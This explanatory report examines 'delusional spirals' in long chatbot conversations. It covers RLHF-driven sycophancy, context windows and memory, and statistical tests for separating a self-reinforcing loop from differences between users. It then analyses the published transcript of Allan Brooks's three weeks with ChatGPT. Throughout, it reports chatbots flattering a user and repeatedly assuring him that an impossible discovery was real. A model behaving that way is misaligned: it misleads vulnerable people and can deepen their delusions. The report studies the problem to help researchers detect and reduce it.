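# Delusional Spirals in Long Chatbot Conversations: Do the Logs Show a Self-Sustaining Loop?

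## How a chatbot conversation can turn into a delusional spiral

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a person and a chatbot increasingly affirm beliefs that are impossible or highly implausible. The term describes the conversation and is not a diagnosis of the person. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), a user offers a grandiose, paranoid or wholly imaginary idea, the chatbot affirms it or helps develop it, and the exchange escalates because it lacks the pushback that a friend or therapist would give.

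In 2025 the press described users who came away from long conversations convinced that they had had a spiritual awakening, that the chatbot was sentient or that they were in a romance with it. In November two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. In December 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) recount this public response in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* and point out that hardly anyone had examined the conversations themselves.

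It is uncertain how many people experience delusional spirals. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) converts this to about half a million people. The figure includes anyone with such signs, whatever the cause. The paper also says that no reported case has yet established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

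### What the model receives at each turn

A chatbot consists of a large language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it, and a program that alternates the user's messages with the model's. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in a technical primer. At every turn, the program gives the model the entire conversation so far, plus standing instructions from the company and sometimes from the user, and the model generates its next message from all of this. The model's parameters stay the same throughout the chat. So if reply 400 is stranger than reply 4, the difference must come from the text the model received, unless it comes from chance or from an update the company made during the chat.

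The context window is the text a model can draw on when it generates a reply, including the reply itself. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* gives its size as one million tokens (word fragments) for newer Claude models and 200,000 for others. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. A chat can continue after it outgrows the window, because chat interfaces can drop the oldest text first and the developer's software can replace earlier text with a summary. The message in which a user first suggested an idea as a guess can therefore fall out of the window while later messages that treat the idea as settled remain in it.

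Text can also carry over from one conversation to another. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) introduced "saved memories", short notes that the system keeps about a user. Willison explains in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that the model has a tool named "bio", and whatever it writes to that tool appears in its context in future conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI added a second kind of memory, "chat history", which draws on a user's past conversations even if the user never asked ChatGPT to remember them. Users can switch both off, or open a Temporary Chat that neither uses nor updates memory. But deleting a chat does not delete the memories that came from it, so a new chat with memory on may start with notes from the deleted one.

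A note saved in a chatbot's memory does not necessarily affect its next reply. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traces errors through systems with memory by planting a false statement, then checking separately whether the statement is still in memory some turns later and whether the model's replies state it or rely on it.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. It probably comes partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage of training. People rate or compare candidate replies, developers fit a reward model that predicts those judgements, and they then train the chatbot to produce replies with high predicted reward. Like other people, raters prefer to hear that they are right. Dohnány and colleagues argue that a chatbot can learn in this way to validate beliefs, true or not,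 because validation feels good to an evaluator in the short term. OpenAI gave a related explanation for its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, saying that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Take a prompt in which the user conveys a false belief, and let $p$ be the chance that the model endorses the belief before RLHF. If developers then optimise only weakly against the reward, with strength $\beta$, that chance changes by approximately

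$$\beta \, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}),$$

where the two $\bar r$ terms are the average rewards of replies that endorse the belief and of replies that do not. The sign depends only on the gap between the averages. If raters' habits have taught the reward model to score agreement higher, training raises sycophancy; if correction scores higher, training lowers it. The factor $p(1-p)$ means that a model which almost never endorses the falsehood to begin with gives the training little to amplify. Under stronger optimisation the averages no longer settle the matter, because a few agreeing replies with extremely high reward can dominate. In their computational experiments Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common.

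The prompt in this analysis can be a whole dialogue, but the result applies to one reply at a time. A model with this fault could keep agreeing with the user for a thousand messages even if no reply made the next one worse.

### Delusions and "AI psychosis"

The DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". They may be persecutory, grandiose or erotomanic (in which the sufferer is convinced that someone is in love with them). Psychosis is a wider condition in which delusions occur with hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, and trouble functioning in daily life.

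Newspapers came to call the 2025 cases "AI psychosis", a term many researchers dislike. Moore and colleagues use "AI delusions", which names a symptom without implying a diagnosis. Hamilton Morrin, a psychosis researcher at King's College London, and his colleagues reviewed 20 cases reported in the media. They found delusions but no evidence that chatbots had caused hallucinations or thought disorder, so Morrin suggested the term "AI-associated delusions", as DIGIT reported.

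In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, says he expected a wave of patients after reading about the phenomenon but did not get one. He thinks the label groups together several things that a doctor would want to distinguish. A chatbot might be the catalyst of symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis, which he considers very rare. It might also amplify an existing illness, co-author a story that pushes the user towards risky action, or only be the object of a delusion, as radios and televisions were before it.

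A chat log seldom contains enough information to decide between these. It includes no family history or clinical interview, and it may not show whether a belief is fixed in the manual's sense. But researchers can count endorsements, which are messages from the user or the chatbot that affirm a delusional claim as true.

### A loop, or the same failure many times

Hundreds of endorsements by the chatbot in a transcript do not by themselves support the conclusion that the conversation was a self-sustaining loop. In such a loop, one instance of the behaviour raises the chance of the next, so the behaviour continues after its first trigger has gone. Failures are independent when the chance of one at each reply does not depend on earlier failures. If that chance is high, independent failures can also number in the hundreds over a long conversation.

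Consider two hypothetical chatbots. The first endorses a user's delusional claim in 80% of its replies, regardless of what came before. The second does so 95% of the time if its previous reply was an endorsement, but only 5% of the time if its previous reply was sober. Only the second has a loop, because each endorsement makes another more likely. It produces fewer endorsements in the long run (50% of replies against 80%), but its unbroken runs of endorsements last twenty replies on average, compared with five for the first. If something forces a single sober reply, the first chatbot still has an 80% chance of endorsing the claim on the next turn. The second has a 5% chance, and its next endorsement comes twenty replies later on average.

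In real conversations, the chance of an endorsement also depends on what the user has just written, so a loop can form in a second way.

### Through the context, or through the user

In the first route, the model's earlier replies directly shape its later ones because they remain in the context window. A language model generates text that fits the text before it, and it can take on a character from the conversation, which Dohnány and colleagues call role-play. If the history contains ten replies in which the assistant confirmed a cosmic mission, an eleventh confirmation fits better than a sudden retraction. This loop could continue even if the user's convictions never changed.

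On ordinary tasks, some models make more mistakes when the conversation already contains their own mistakes. Experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models histories of a long task and varied how many of their earlier answers were wrong. Accuracy fell as the history grew longer, even when it contained no errors, and fell further as the share of errors rose. The paper calls this further drop self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it, but the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show it. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable regardless of the error rate in the history. The experiments measured only wrong answers on a task, so they don't show whether the same effect makes models more likely to endorse a delusion.

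In the second route, the chatbot's reply strengthens the user's belief, the user writes the next prompt with more conviction, and the model responds to that prompt. Augustin and colleagues cite early findings that sycophantic replies make people more certain of what they believe, and that models become more sycophantic when users state a belief with more certainty. This loop can continue even if the model doesn't see its own earlier replies, because their effect on the user shapes each new message.

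Dohnány and colleagues describe the two routes as operating together and call this "bidirectional belief amplification." In their account, reinforced beliefs return to the chatbot through the conversation and further influence its output. They compare the result to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which two people share and reinforce one delusion. Augustin and colleagues accept the comparison only as a metaphor, since a chatbot has no beliefs to share. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their own proposal speculative.

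The user route also has a rival explanation that is hard to rule out from a transcript. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a clinical overview, considers it equally plausible that people who are already vulnerable start using chatbots intensively. Torous gives the example of a person in the early stages of schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The illness would probably develop even without the chatbot. That person's prompts would grow more delusional from week to week whatever the replies contained, and the log could look just like one in which the replies had made the delusions worse.

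### Why the remedy depends on the answer

If the failures are independent of each other, starting a new chat does little to help, because the user brings the same claim and the chatbot is just as likely to endorse it. Developers have to change the model itself. Shapira and colleagues derive one way to do this, which is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward during training. The penalty is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before RLHF. Such retraining would also weaken a loop, because it makes the first endorsement less likely.

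A loop that runs through the context is easier to interrupt. Starting a new chat clears the context window, and software could also leave the model's earlier replies out of its input. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested the second approach on mathematics problems that users reveal piece by piece over several turns. Removing the earlier replies partly restored performance, and in the cases that recovered, the researchers often found that an invented detail or flawed step had carried over from turn to turn. A specific interruption mid-conversation may also work. Research summarised in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) suggests that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once someone shows them where it is.

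Starting a new conversation doesn't always remove the old material, because stored memory or the user can put it back into the context window. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues got a ritual message from the chatbot, meant to preserve its personality, and pasted it into one conversation after another. If the loop runs through the user, a new conversation also leaves the user's belief unchanged. The interruption has to reach the person, such as a night's sleep, a break from the chatbot, or someone else who reads the exchange and disagrees.

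## Four signatures of a loop, and what else could produce them

If a chatbot's failures, meaning replies that endorse a delusional claim, come from a self-sustaining loop, the conversation log should show four signatures. Failures become more frequent per message as the chat goes on (length dependence). They bunch together more than expected from their overall rate (clustering). They continue after their initial trigger has gone (persistence). The model's earlier replies change the chance of the next failure, independently of anything the user wrote (dependence on the model's prior outputs). The same reasoning applies to any behaviour that a researcher can mark as present or absent in a message.

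Only dependence on prior outputs concerns the mechanism itself. Length dependence, clustering and persistence are symptoms, and each can appear in a log where no reply influenced any other. Economists had already encountered this problem in data on who works.

### Why a past failure predicts the next one

People who have been unemployed before are more likely to be unemployed again. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two possible explanations. In true state dependence, unemployment itself changes a person's prospects, for example by depriving them of work experience, so an otherwise identical person who had kept their job would now do better. In spurious state dependence, people differ from the start in ways the data don't include, and past unemployment is only a sign of those differences.

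The policy consequences differ. A temporary programme that keeps people in work has lasting benefits only if the dependence is true.

Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn and puts it back, and a red ball means the event happens.

- **Identical urns.** Everyone's urn holds the same mix. Past draws carry no information about later ones.
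- **Different urns.** The mix differs from person to person but never changes. A run of red balls suggests an urn with many red balls in it, so the past predicts the future although no draw affects another.
- **Self-altering urns.** All urns start alike, but each red draw adds more red balls to the urn. Here the past does change the future.
- **Drifting urns.** All urns start alike, and after every draw someone swaps a random handful of balls for others from a large common urn, whatever colour came up. Recent draws predict the next one better than old draws do, yet still no draw affects another.

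In a loop, delusional messages make later delusional messages more likely. Stable differences between users, topics or conversations could produce similar patterns without a loop. So could changes over time that earlier messages didn't cause. For example, a user's illness might worsen over several weeks, or a chat might wander from physics to personal destiny and back.

To tell these apart, a researcher needs the history of each person over time, and has to allow for each person's own baseline. Heckman writes this as a regression:

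$$d(i,t) = \phi(i) + \delta \sum_{t'<t} d(i,t') + U(i,t)$$

Here $d(i,t)$ is 1 if woman $i$ works in year $t$ and 0 if she doesn't, $\phi(i)$ is her own baseline, $\delta$ is the effect of each earlier year of work, and $U$ is noise. If the researcher gives everyone the same baseline, the differences between women's baselines become part of $U$. Women with high baselines have also worked more in the past, so the estimate of $\delta$ is too high and can be positive even if the true value is zero. The same bias arises if $i$ is a chat and $d$ marks a failure.

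The error can be large. In the American survey data that Heckman used, roughly 80% of married women aged 45 to 59 either worked in every year of a three-year period or in none, which looks like very strong dependence on the past. He found some true state dependence in this group after allowing for differences between the women, but methods that controlled poorly for those differences "dramatically overstate" the effect. For women aged 30 to 44, the evidence of state dependence was weak. He also found that the unmeasured differences between women drifted over time, so a fixed baseline for each person was too simple. The same may be true of a fixed baseline for each chat.

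### Length dependence

Length dependence means that the rate of failures per message rises as a conversation goes on. The share of chats with at least one failure is not evidence of this, because it grows with length even when the failure rate is constant. If a chatbot fails in 5% of its replies regardless of what came before, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ replies is $1-0.95^n$, which is 40% for 10 replies and 99.4% for 100.

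So the plot should show the failure rate at each position, meaning the share of all fifth replies that are failures, the share of all fiftieth replies, and so on. This rate can rise even if no chat gets worse, because only longer chats have a fiftieth reply, and those chats may have had more failures from the start. A user who is told she has overturned modern physics may well keep typing longer than one who is told she has made an algebra mistake.

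Suppose half of all chats have a constant failure rate of 2% per reply, and the other half have a constant rate of 40%. After each reply, users have a 5% chance of stopping in the low-failure chats and a 1% chance in the high-failure chats. The pooled failure rate is then 21% at the first reply, 28% at the 21st, 36% at the 51st, and 39% at the 101st. The curve rises smoothly and then levels off, as it might in a loop, even though the failure rate never changes within any chat. It rises because the low-failure chats end sooner and make up less and less of the average.

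*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes the opposite case. The rate at which released convicts reoffend falls with time since release, and this can happen even if no individual becomes less dangerous. In the paper's illustration, 80% of a group have a constant risk of 0.06 and the rest have a constant risk of 0.01. The pooled rate starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01 because the high-risk people return to prison sooner, so the low-risk people make up a growing share of those still free.

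Selection of this kind can even reverse a trend. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) shows that among sessions of the same length on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, askers are less likely to accept each successive answer a user writes. Pooling sessions of all lengths makes later answers appear more likely to be accepted, because users who have long sessions write better answers overall and write most of the later ones. Similarly, a flat pooled curve in chat logs could hide a real deterioration within chats.

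Lerman recommends comparing sessions of the same length and checking the result with a shuffle test. A researcher can do this for chats by shuffling the order of replies within each conversation. Each chat keeps its length and number of failures, so any rise that remains in the pooled curve is there because longer chats have higher failure rates overall. If the real curve is steeper than the shuffled one, the failure rate rises within chats.

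Comparing chats of equal final length can mislead, because the replies partly determine the length. If users tend to leave just after a sober reply, the last reply will be sober unusually often, and the failure rate will seem to dip at the end. If a shocking reply makes them leave, the rate will seem to jump there. An experiment can avoid this by fixing the number of turns in advance.

A rise within individual chats still doesn't establish a loop. The user may have grown more convinced for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, and long inputs can degrade a model's output on their own, as they did in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A useful test compares histories of equal length with and without earlier failures. If both produce the same rise, length alone explains it.

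The rise that a loop produces can also level off. The chatbot in the earlier example follows an endorsement with another 95% of the time, and a sober reply with an endorsement 5% of the time. If it starts out sober, its failure rate is 5% at the first reply, 33% at the tenth and 48% at the thirtieth, then stays near 50%. A log that began a few dozen messages into such a chat would show almost no length dependence, even though the loop is strong.

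### Clustering

Clustering means failures occur together, or close in time, more often than their separate rates predict. The obvious test compares the failure rate just after a failure with the overall rate. If the log mixes different kinds of chats, this test can show a strong effect even when one failure doesn't make another more likely.

If the same two kinds of chat, half with a failure rate of 2% and half with 40%, are now all equally long, the overall failure rate is 21%. In 1,000 replies from each kind, the good chats contain 20 failures and the bad chats contain 400. So of the 420 replies that come just after a failure, 400 are in bad chats, where 40% of them (160) will also be failures, and 20 are in good chats, where 2% of them (0.4 on average) will be. The failure rate just after a failure is therefore 160.4 out of 420, or 38%, compared with 16% after a sober reply. The rate more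 than doubles even though there is no loop, because a chat that has just had a failure is probably a bad one.

Looking at later replies helps to expose this. In the mixture, the failure rate after a failure is 38% on the next reply and still 38% ten or fifty replies later, because a bad chat stays bad. Suppose instead that all chats are alike, and that a failure raises the chance of failure on the next reply to 38% while a sober reply lowers it to 16%. The overall rate is again 21%, but the rate falls to 25% two replies after a failure and 22% three replies after it, because the effect of a single failure fades.

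A researcher can also make the comparison within each chat, so that fixed differences between chats don't affect the result. In a short chat, however, the failure rate expected by chance after a failure is noticeably lower than the overall rate. If 4 of 10 replies are failures in random order, the reply after a failure is equally likely to be any of the other nine, three of which are failures, so the expected rate is 33% rather than 40%. Shuffling the replies within each chat gives the correct baseline.

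Drift is harder to deal with. Statisticians have a standard model for events that trigger further events, which Hawkes (1971), in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes*, introduced and suggested for epidemics and the firing of neurons. In a self-exciting process, the rate of events at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \nu + \sum_{t_i<t} g(t-t_i),$$

where $\nu$ is a background rate, at which events would arrive without any help from earlier ones, and each past event, at time $t_i$, adds an amount $g$ that usually fades. Time can also run in discrete steps, as the review *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) points out, so in a chat it can simply count replies.

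The total of $g$ over all later times is the branching ratio $n$, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. If $n$ is below 1, the long-run rate is $\nu/(1-n)$. Suppose a chatbot produces one spontaneous failure per 100 replies and each failure directly triggers 0.8 more on average. The log will then average five failures per 100 replies, four of which would not have happened without an earlier one.

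The branching ratio also measures how self-sustaining a loop is. At a ratio of 0.8, one trigger leads to 5 failures on average, counting the first, and at 0.95 it leads to 20. Bursts at both ratios eventually die out, but above 1 a burst can keep growing without a new trigger.

But Hawkes showed that a process without self-excitation, whose rate fluctuates for outside reasons, can have the same average rate as a self-exciting one and the same correlation between events at every distance in time. So a fading correlation can distinguish a loop from *fixed* differences between chats, but not from a background rate that changes over time. *The statistical physics of discovering exogenous and endogenous factors* (2020) finds that fitting a Hawkes model doesn't separate the two either when the self-excitation lasts about as long as the outside fluctuation, or longer. In a chat, the background rate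 might depend on the user's state of mind. If a sleepless weekend and the influence of an endorsement both last for 200 messages, we may not be able to tell from the timing of failures which one is causing them.

According to *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026), a model that leaves out changes in the background rate overestimates the branching ratio, possibly by so much that the process seems almost self-sustaining. The paper therefore compares the self-exciting explanation with an outside explanation that has the same number of parameters and the same time resolution. A test of chat logs that allows a flexible loop but only a constant background would be biased towards finding a loop.

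A record of the suspected outside cause would help much more. Hawkes notes that if a second series of events drives the first, the correlation between the two series can distinguish this from self-excitation. In a chat, the user's messages are the natural second series, and researchers can label them the same way as the replies.

Different behaviours can also cluster. If 10% of replies flatter the user and 20% claim that the chatbot is conscious, both would appear in 2% of replies if the two behaviours were unrelated. A higher figure might mean that one leads to the other, or only that some conversations are about machine consciousness and bring out both.

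### Persistence

Persistence means that the behaviour continues for many messages, including after its trigger has gone or someone has challenged the claim. Long runs of failures are the easier part to measure. If the chance of another failure after a failure is $p$, the average run lasts $1/(1-p)$ replies. The average run is therefore 1.25 replies if failures occur independently in 20% of replies, and 5 replies if each failure has an 80% chance of being followed by another.

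These two chatbots can have the same overall failure rate. If the one with long runs fails 5% of the time after a sober reply, it also fails in 20% of its replies overall. In 1,000 replies, each would produce about 200 failures, in roughly 160 short runs for one chatbot and about 40 long runs for the other.

A chatbot that fails independently in 80% of its replies will have runs of failures that average 5 replies, even without a loop. Run length is therefore informative only when compared with the failure rate in the same chat, preferably in the same stretch of it. Labelling errors also distort run length. If the labeller randomly misses one failure in five, runs that really average 5 replies will appear to average 2.8. If the labeller also reads the preceding messages, its errors can carry over from one message to the next and make runs look longer than they are.

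A chatbot's failure to recover after the trigger is gone is stronger evidence of a loop than a long run. If a user insists for thirty messages that he is a prophet and the chatbot agrees almost every time, the trigger is present throughout. Suppose his sister then takes over and asks neutrally whether there is any evidence for the claim. If the chatbot answers as soberly as it would in a new chat, the earlier endorsements had no lasting effect on it. If it endorses the claim much more often than it would in a new chat, something in the conversation is keeping the behaviour going.

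The chatbot's reply has to be compared with its reply in a new chat, because a challenge can make it less credulous than it was a moment ago and still leave it far more credulous than it would have been without the history. The delusional claim also has to come up again. If the user asks for a soup recipe instead, the chatbot has no delusion to endorse, so a sensible reply doesn't show whether it has recovered.

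In a log, triggers rarely disappear at random. A user may start to question a belief because his conviction is already fading, or because the chatbot has already become more careful. Either would make the questioning look more effective than it was. A trigger that seems to have gone may also remain in the chatbot's stored memory or standing instructions, which would make removing it look less effective than it is.

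*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) treats avoiding an unsafe reply and recovering from one as separate capabilities, and argues that evaluations should test both. For example, a chatbot might very rarely endorse a delusional claim but almost never retract it when it does. A test that looks only at the first reply would score this chatbot above one that endorses such claims half the time but retracts them at the first challenge.

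### Dependence on the model's prior outputs

Let $c_t$ be 1 if the chatbot's reply at turn $t$ is a failure, let $U_t$ be all the user's messages up to that turn, and let $C_{t-1}$ be all the chatbot's earlier replies. The model depends on its prior outputs if

$$P(c_t = 1 \mid U_t, C_{t-1})$$

changes when $C_{t-1}$ changes and $U_t$ stays the same. This is the loop through the context in its barest form. The difficulty is that in a real conversation $U_t$ and $C_{t-1}$ change together.

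A log can look strongly self-reinforcing even when the whole pattern comes from the user. Suppose a chatbot endorses the delusion 90% of the time if the user's latest message does, and 5% of the time otherwise. Its replies affect neither its later replies nor the user. The user's conviction comes and goes slowly by itself. Each of his messages has a 90% chance of endorsing the delusion if his previous one did, and a 10% chance if it didn't. In the log, the chatbot will endorse the delusion 78% of the time after a reply that endorsed it, and 20% of the time after one that didn't.

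Comparing only replies that follow the same kind of user message removes the illusion in this example, because the failure rate is then 90% for one kind and 5% for the other, whatever the previous reply was. In real conversations, two messages with the same label can differ greatly in tone and certainty, and the chatbot's previous reply may contain clues about the user's conviction that the label misses. That reply will then help predict the next failure even if it did not influence the failure.

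Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed a definition of causality for situations like this, where researchers have only records over time. One series causes another, in Granger's sense, if its past helps predict the other better than all other available information does alone. If each series causes the other, there is feedback. Granger's practical version uses linear prediction, which suits quantities such as prices better than yes-or-no labels. Chamberlain (1982), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, therefore restates the definition for discrete data: $y$ does not cause $x$ if, given the past of $x$, the past of $y$ adds no information about $x$.

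This definition fits the loop through the user. A researcher can test whether the chatbot's endorsements help predict the user's later endorsements beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict, and then run the same test in the other direction. The loop through the context instead concerns the effect of a series on itself, which Granger mentions but sets aside, saying that it needs new concepts. This loop is closer to Heckman's problem of state dependence.

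Prediction can mislead if the data omit something important. Granger gives an example in which a hidden series drives an outcome and researchers have two noisy measurements of that series. Either measurement, used without the other, counts as a cause of the outcome, although neither influences it. In a chat, the hidden series could be the user's conviction. His messages express it imperfectly, and the chatbot's replies also reflect it because they respond to those messages. Granger also warns that a one-way influence can look like feedback if the observations are too far apart. Counting endorsements per day instead of per message would risk this error.

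For these reasons, a log can show the order of events but not whether one influenced another. Mehta and colleagues, who apply Granger's reasoning to donated chat logs, say that temporal dependence is necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim. They consider an experiment that manipulates the chatbot's behaviour the gold standard, but think it would be unethical to run one on people at risk of delusions.

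Researchers can test the loop through the context without exposing anyone to a delusional chatbot. They can take a recorded conversation, keep every user message unchanged, and replace the model's endorsing replies with sober ones of similar length. The model then writes the next reply many times from each version. Both versions contain the same user messages, and so the same signs of the user's illness, mood or conviction. If the model endorses the delusion in 60% of replies after the original history and 20% after the altered one, the difference must come from its earlier replies. Deleting the endorsing replies is simpler, but it also shortens the history, so replacing them gives a cleaner comparison.

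The swap is still imperfect because the user's messages refer to the replies he originally received. He may write "you were right about my mission" right after a substituted reply that calls the mission implausible. The model might treat this as a misunderstanding to correct, or as evidence that it had agreed. A careful experiment would include conversations with few such references, or swap only replies that the user never mentions again.

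Because the test holds the user's messages fixed, it also can't detect a loop that runs through the user. Those messages already reflect any effect the original replies had on him. Even if the swap makes no difference, the chatbot may have strengthened his belief, and his stronger belief may have drawn out more endorsements. Testing for that requires live participants or a simulated user who can respond to the altered replies.

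### Rival explanations and separating tests

Researchers can largely test for length dependence and clustering with logs alone, if they have whole conversations and labels for both the user's and the chatbot's messages. Decisive tests of persistence and dependence on prior outputs require altering the conversation.

| Signature | Rival explanation | Separating test |
|---|---|---|
| **Length dependence:** the failure rate per message rises during the chat | Bad chats last longer and dominate the later positions; long inputs degrade replies even without earlier failures | Compare the pooled curve with one from replies shuffled within each chat; then compare histories of equal length with and without earlier failures |
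| **Clustering:** failures occur together, or close in time, more often than their separate rates predict | Some users, topics or chats have higher rates throughout; the user's state drifts | Compare rates within each chat and at increasing distances from a failure; include the user's messages and a flexible background rate |
| **Persistence:** failures continue for many messages, including after the trigger has gone or someone has challenged the claim | The trigger is still present; the failure rate is high but failures are independent | Remove the trigger, raise the claim again neutrally, and compare the reply with one from a new chat |
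| **Dependence on prior outputs:** the model's earlier replies change the chance of failure | The user's conviction drives both the earlier and the later replies | Swap or delete the model's earlier replies while the user's messages stay fixed |

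## What the published transcripts of 2025 show

In August 2025 the New York Times published *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, in which Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman analyzed one such spiral from beginning to end. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old business owner from Toronto, had given the newspaper his conversation with ChatGPT. Most other cases from that year reached the public as excerpts that a user, a reporter or a lawyer had chosen.

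### Three weeks with ChatGPT

Futurism reports that Brooks had long used ChatGPT for recipes and financial advice. The long conversation began with a question about the number pi. When he offered some loose thoughts about how mathematics describes the world, ChatGPT praised them, and together they developed these thoughts into a supposed new kind of mathematics. According to Fortune's *Chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready* (2026), Brooks became convinced that his discovery could disrupt the internet and make a levitation beam possible. Wilkins writes in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Brooks went without food and sleep to keep talking, and emailed officials across North America to warn them.

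He spent about 300 hours on the conversation over 21 days, or more than 14 hours a day. He wrote some 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote over a million. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times. In a summary of the case for psychiatrists, Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues quote one request that began "You're not just hyping me up, right", and write that ChatGPT reassured him over 50 times that the discovery was real. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that the chance of its being true was close to zero.

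The most noticeable sign of a loop is that ChatGPT kept affirming the discovery for three weeks although Brooks kept questioning it. But a chatbot without any loop could do the same if its failure rate were high enough. If it failed each reality check with 90% probability, independently of the others, about one in 200 users who asked fifty times would be reassured every time, while nearly nine in ten would get a sober answer within twenty attempts. A newspaper is much more likely to hear from a user who was reassured every time than from the others.

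The checks were also weak. When the man asked the chatbot, his collaborator, whether he was being hyped up, he was questioning the claim but also inviting a particular answer. His own belief, the most obvious trigger, was present throughout.

GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in this case, can take in at most 128,000 tokens, or very roughly 95,000 words, so towards the end it could receive less than a tenth of the conversation at once. The opening exchange, in which the idea was only a guess, may have triggered the behaviour, but it must have dropped out of the model's input long before then. ChatGPT still kept endorsing the idea, so something more recent was sustaining the behaviour, whether that was Brooks's later messages, ChatGPT's later replies or notes in its stored memory.

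ChatGPT wrote about eleven words for every one of Brooks's, so its own earlier replies probably made up most of the text it received at each turn. This makes a loop through the context plausible, but it doesn't show that those replies influenced the model more than Brooks's messages did. His messages were short, but the model had to answer them.

As for length dependence, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Times that ChatGPT's tone changed early on from straightforward and accurate to flattering. A loop that began with straightforward replies would produce this pattern of an early rise in flattery followed by a long plateau. However, at about the same point, Brooks moved from asking about pi, which has a textbook answer and gives a model little to flatter, to offering ideas of his own. A sycophantic model would then have had something to praise in every message, so its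 replies could have become flattering even if none of them had influenced the next.

Brooks had no psychiatric history, but his state of mind may well have changed during those weeks. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the Times, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. Mania would have made his messages more excited whatever ChatGPT replied. But the conversation kept him awake, and lack of sleep can bring on mania, so the chat could also have helped cause the episode. The transcript is consistent with both explanations.

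### Gemini with the history and without it

Hill and Freedman also had two other chatbots, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick up Brooks's conversation at various points and write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had at each point. In one message, Brooks said he was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day. All three chatbots urged him to eat and assured him that he was making breakthroughs.

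This is an informal version of a replay, an experiment that gives a model a fixed conversation history and records its next reply. Gemini had dismissed the discovery when Brooks himself asked about it without the history, but a Gemini model endorsed it with the history in its context. So the failure wasn't peculiar to GPT-4o, and it wasn't simply due to Gemini being unable to recognise an implausible claim.

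The two Gemini answers differ in more than the conversation history, though. Brooks had doubts and asked Gemini how likely the whole story was to be true, whereas the reporters' Gemini was replying to an excited message in the middle of a collaboration. Brooks and the reporters may also have used different versions of Gemini. The test was small, and the reporters judged by eye whether replies were similar.

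A bigger problem for the question of a loop is that the test doesn't separate the effect of ChatGPT's replies from that of Brooks's messages. Gemini had either both or neither. The test therefore supports only the claim that Gemini's response depended on the history as a whole. Finding out whether ChatGPT's replies mattered would require replacing them with sober ones and keeping Brooks's messages.

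If the earlier replies did matter, they didn't need to be the model's own. Claude and Gemini were given ChatGPT's replies where theirs would have been. That would fit the account in which a model picks up a character from the text it is given.

The test is less informative about the effect of conversation length. The chatbots responded similarly at every point the reporters tried, so there is no sign that later entry points were worse. But the flattery had set in early, so most points in the conversation came after it had levelled off. A judgement of "similar" could also easily miss a rise in the failure rate from 80% to 95%.

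### Adler's classifiers and the ceiling problem

Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years and did safety research there, got Brooks's permission to study the full transcript. He published his findings on his Substack in October 2025 as *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. His analysis was quantitative, whereas the Times had mostly read and quoted the transcript.

Adler used classifiers that OpenAI had developed for research with MIT and then released publicly. Each has a language model judge whether a piece of conversation shows a particular quality. In a sample of about 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, the classifiers flagged more than 85% for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming the user's "uniqueness". Landymore reports these figures in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, along with Adler's complaint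 that OpenAI could have caught the problem with its own tools.

Adler's shares are per message, which suits this report because the length of a chat can't inflate them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the OpenAI and MIT paper behind the classifiers, aggregates its results by conversation.

The classifiers measure something broader than endorsement of a delusion. If Brooks asks for a shorter version of an email and ChatGPT provides one, that may count as agreement. It would also help to know how often the same classifiers flag ChatGPT's replies in ordinary conversations. If they flagged 60% of those replies, then 85% would look less like a spiral and more like GPT-4o's usual behavior in a conversation that gave it somewhat more to agree with.

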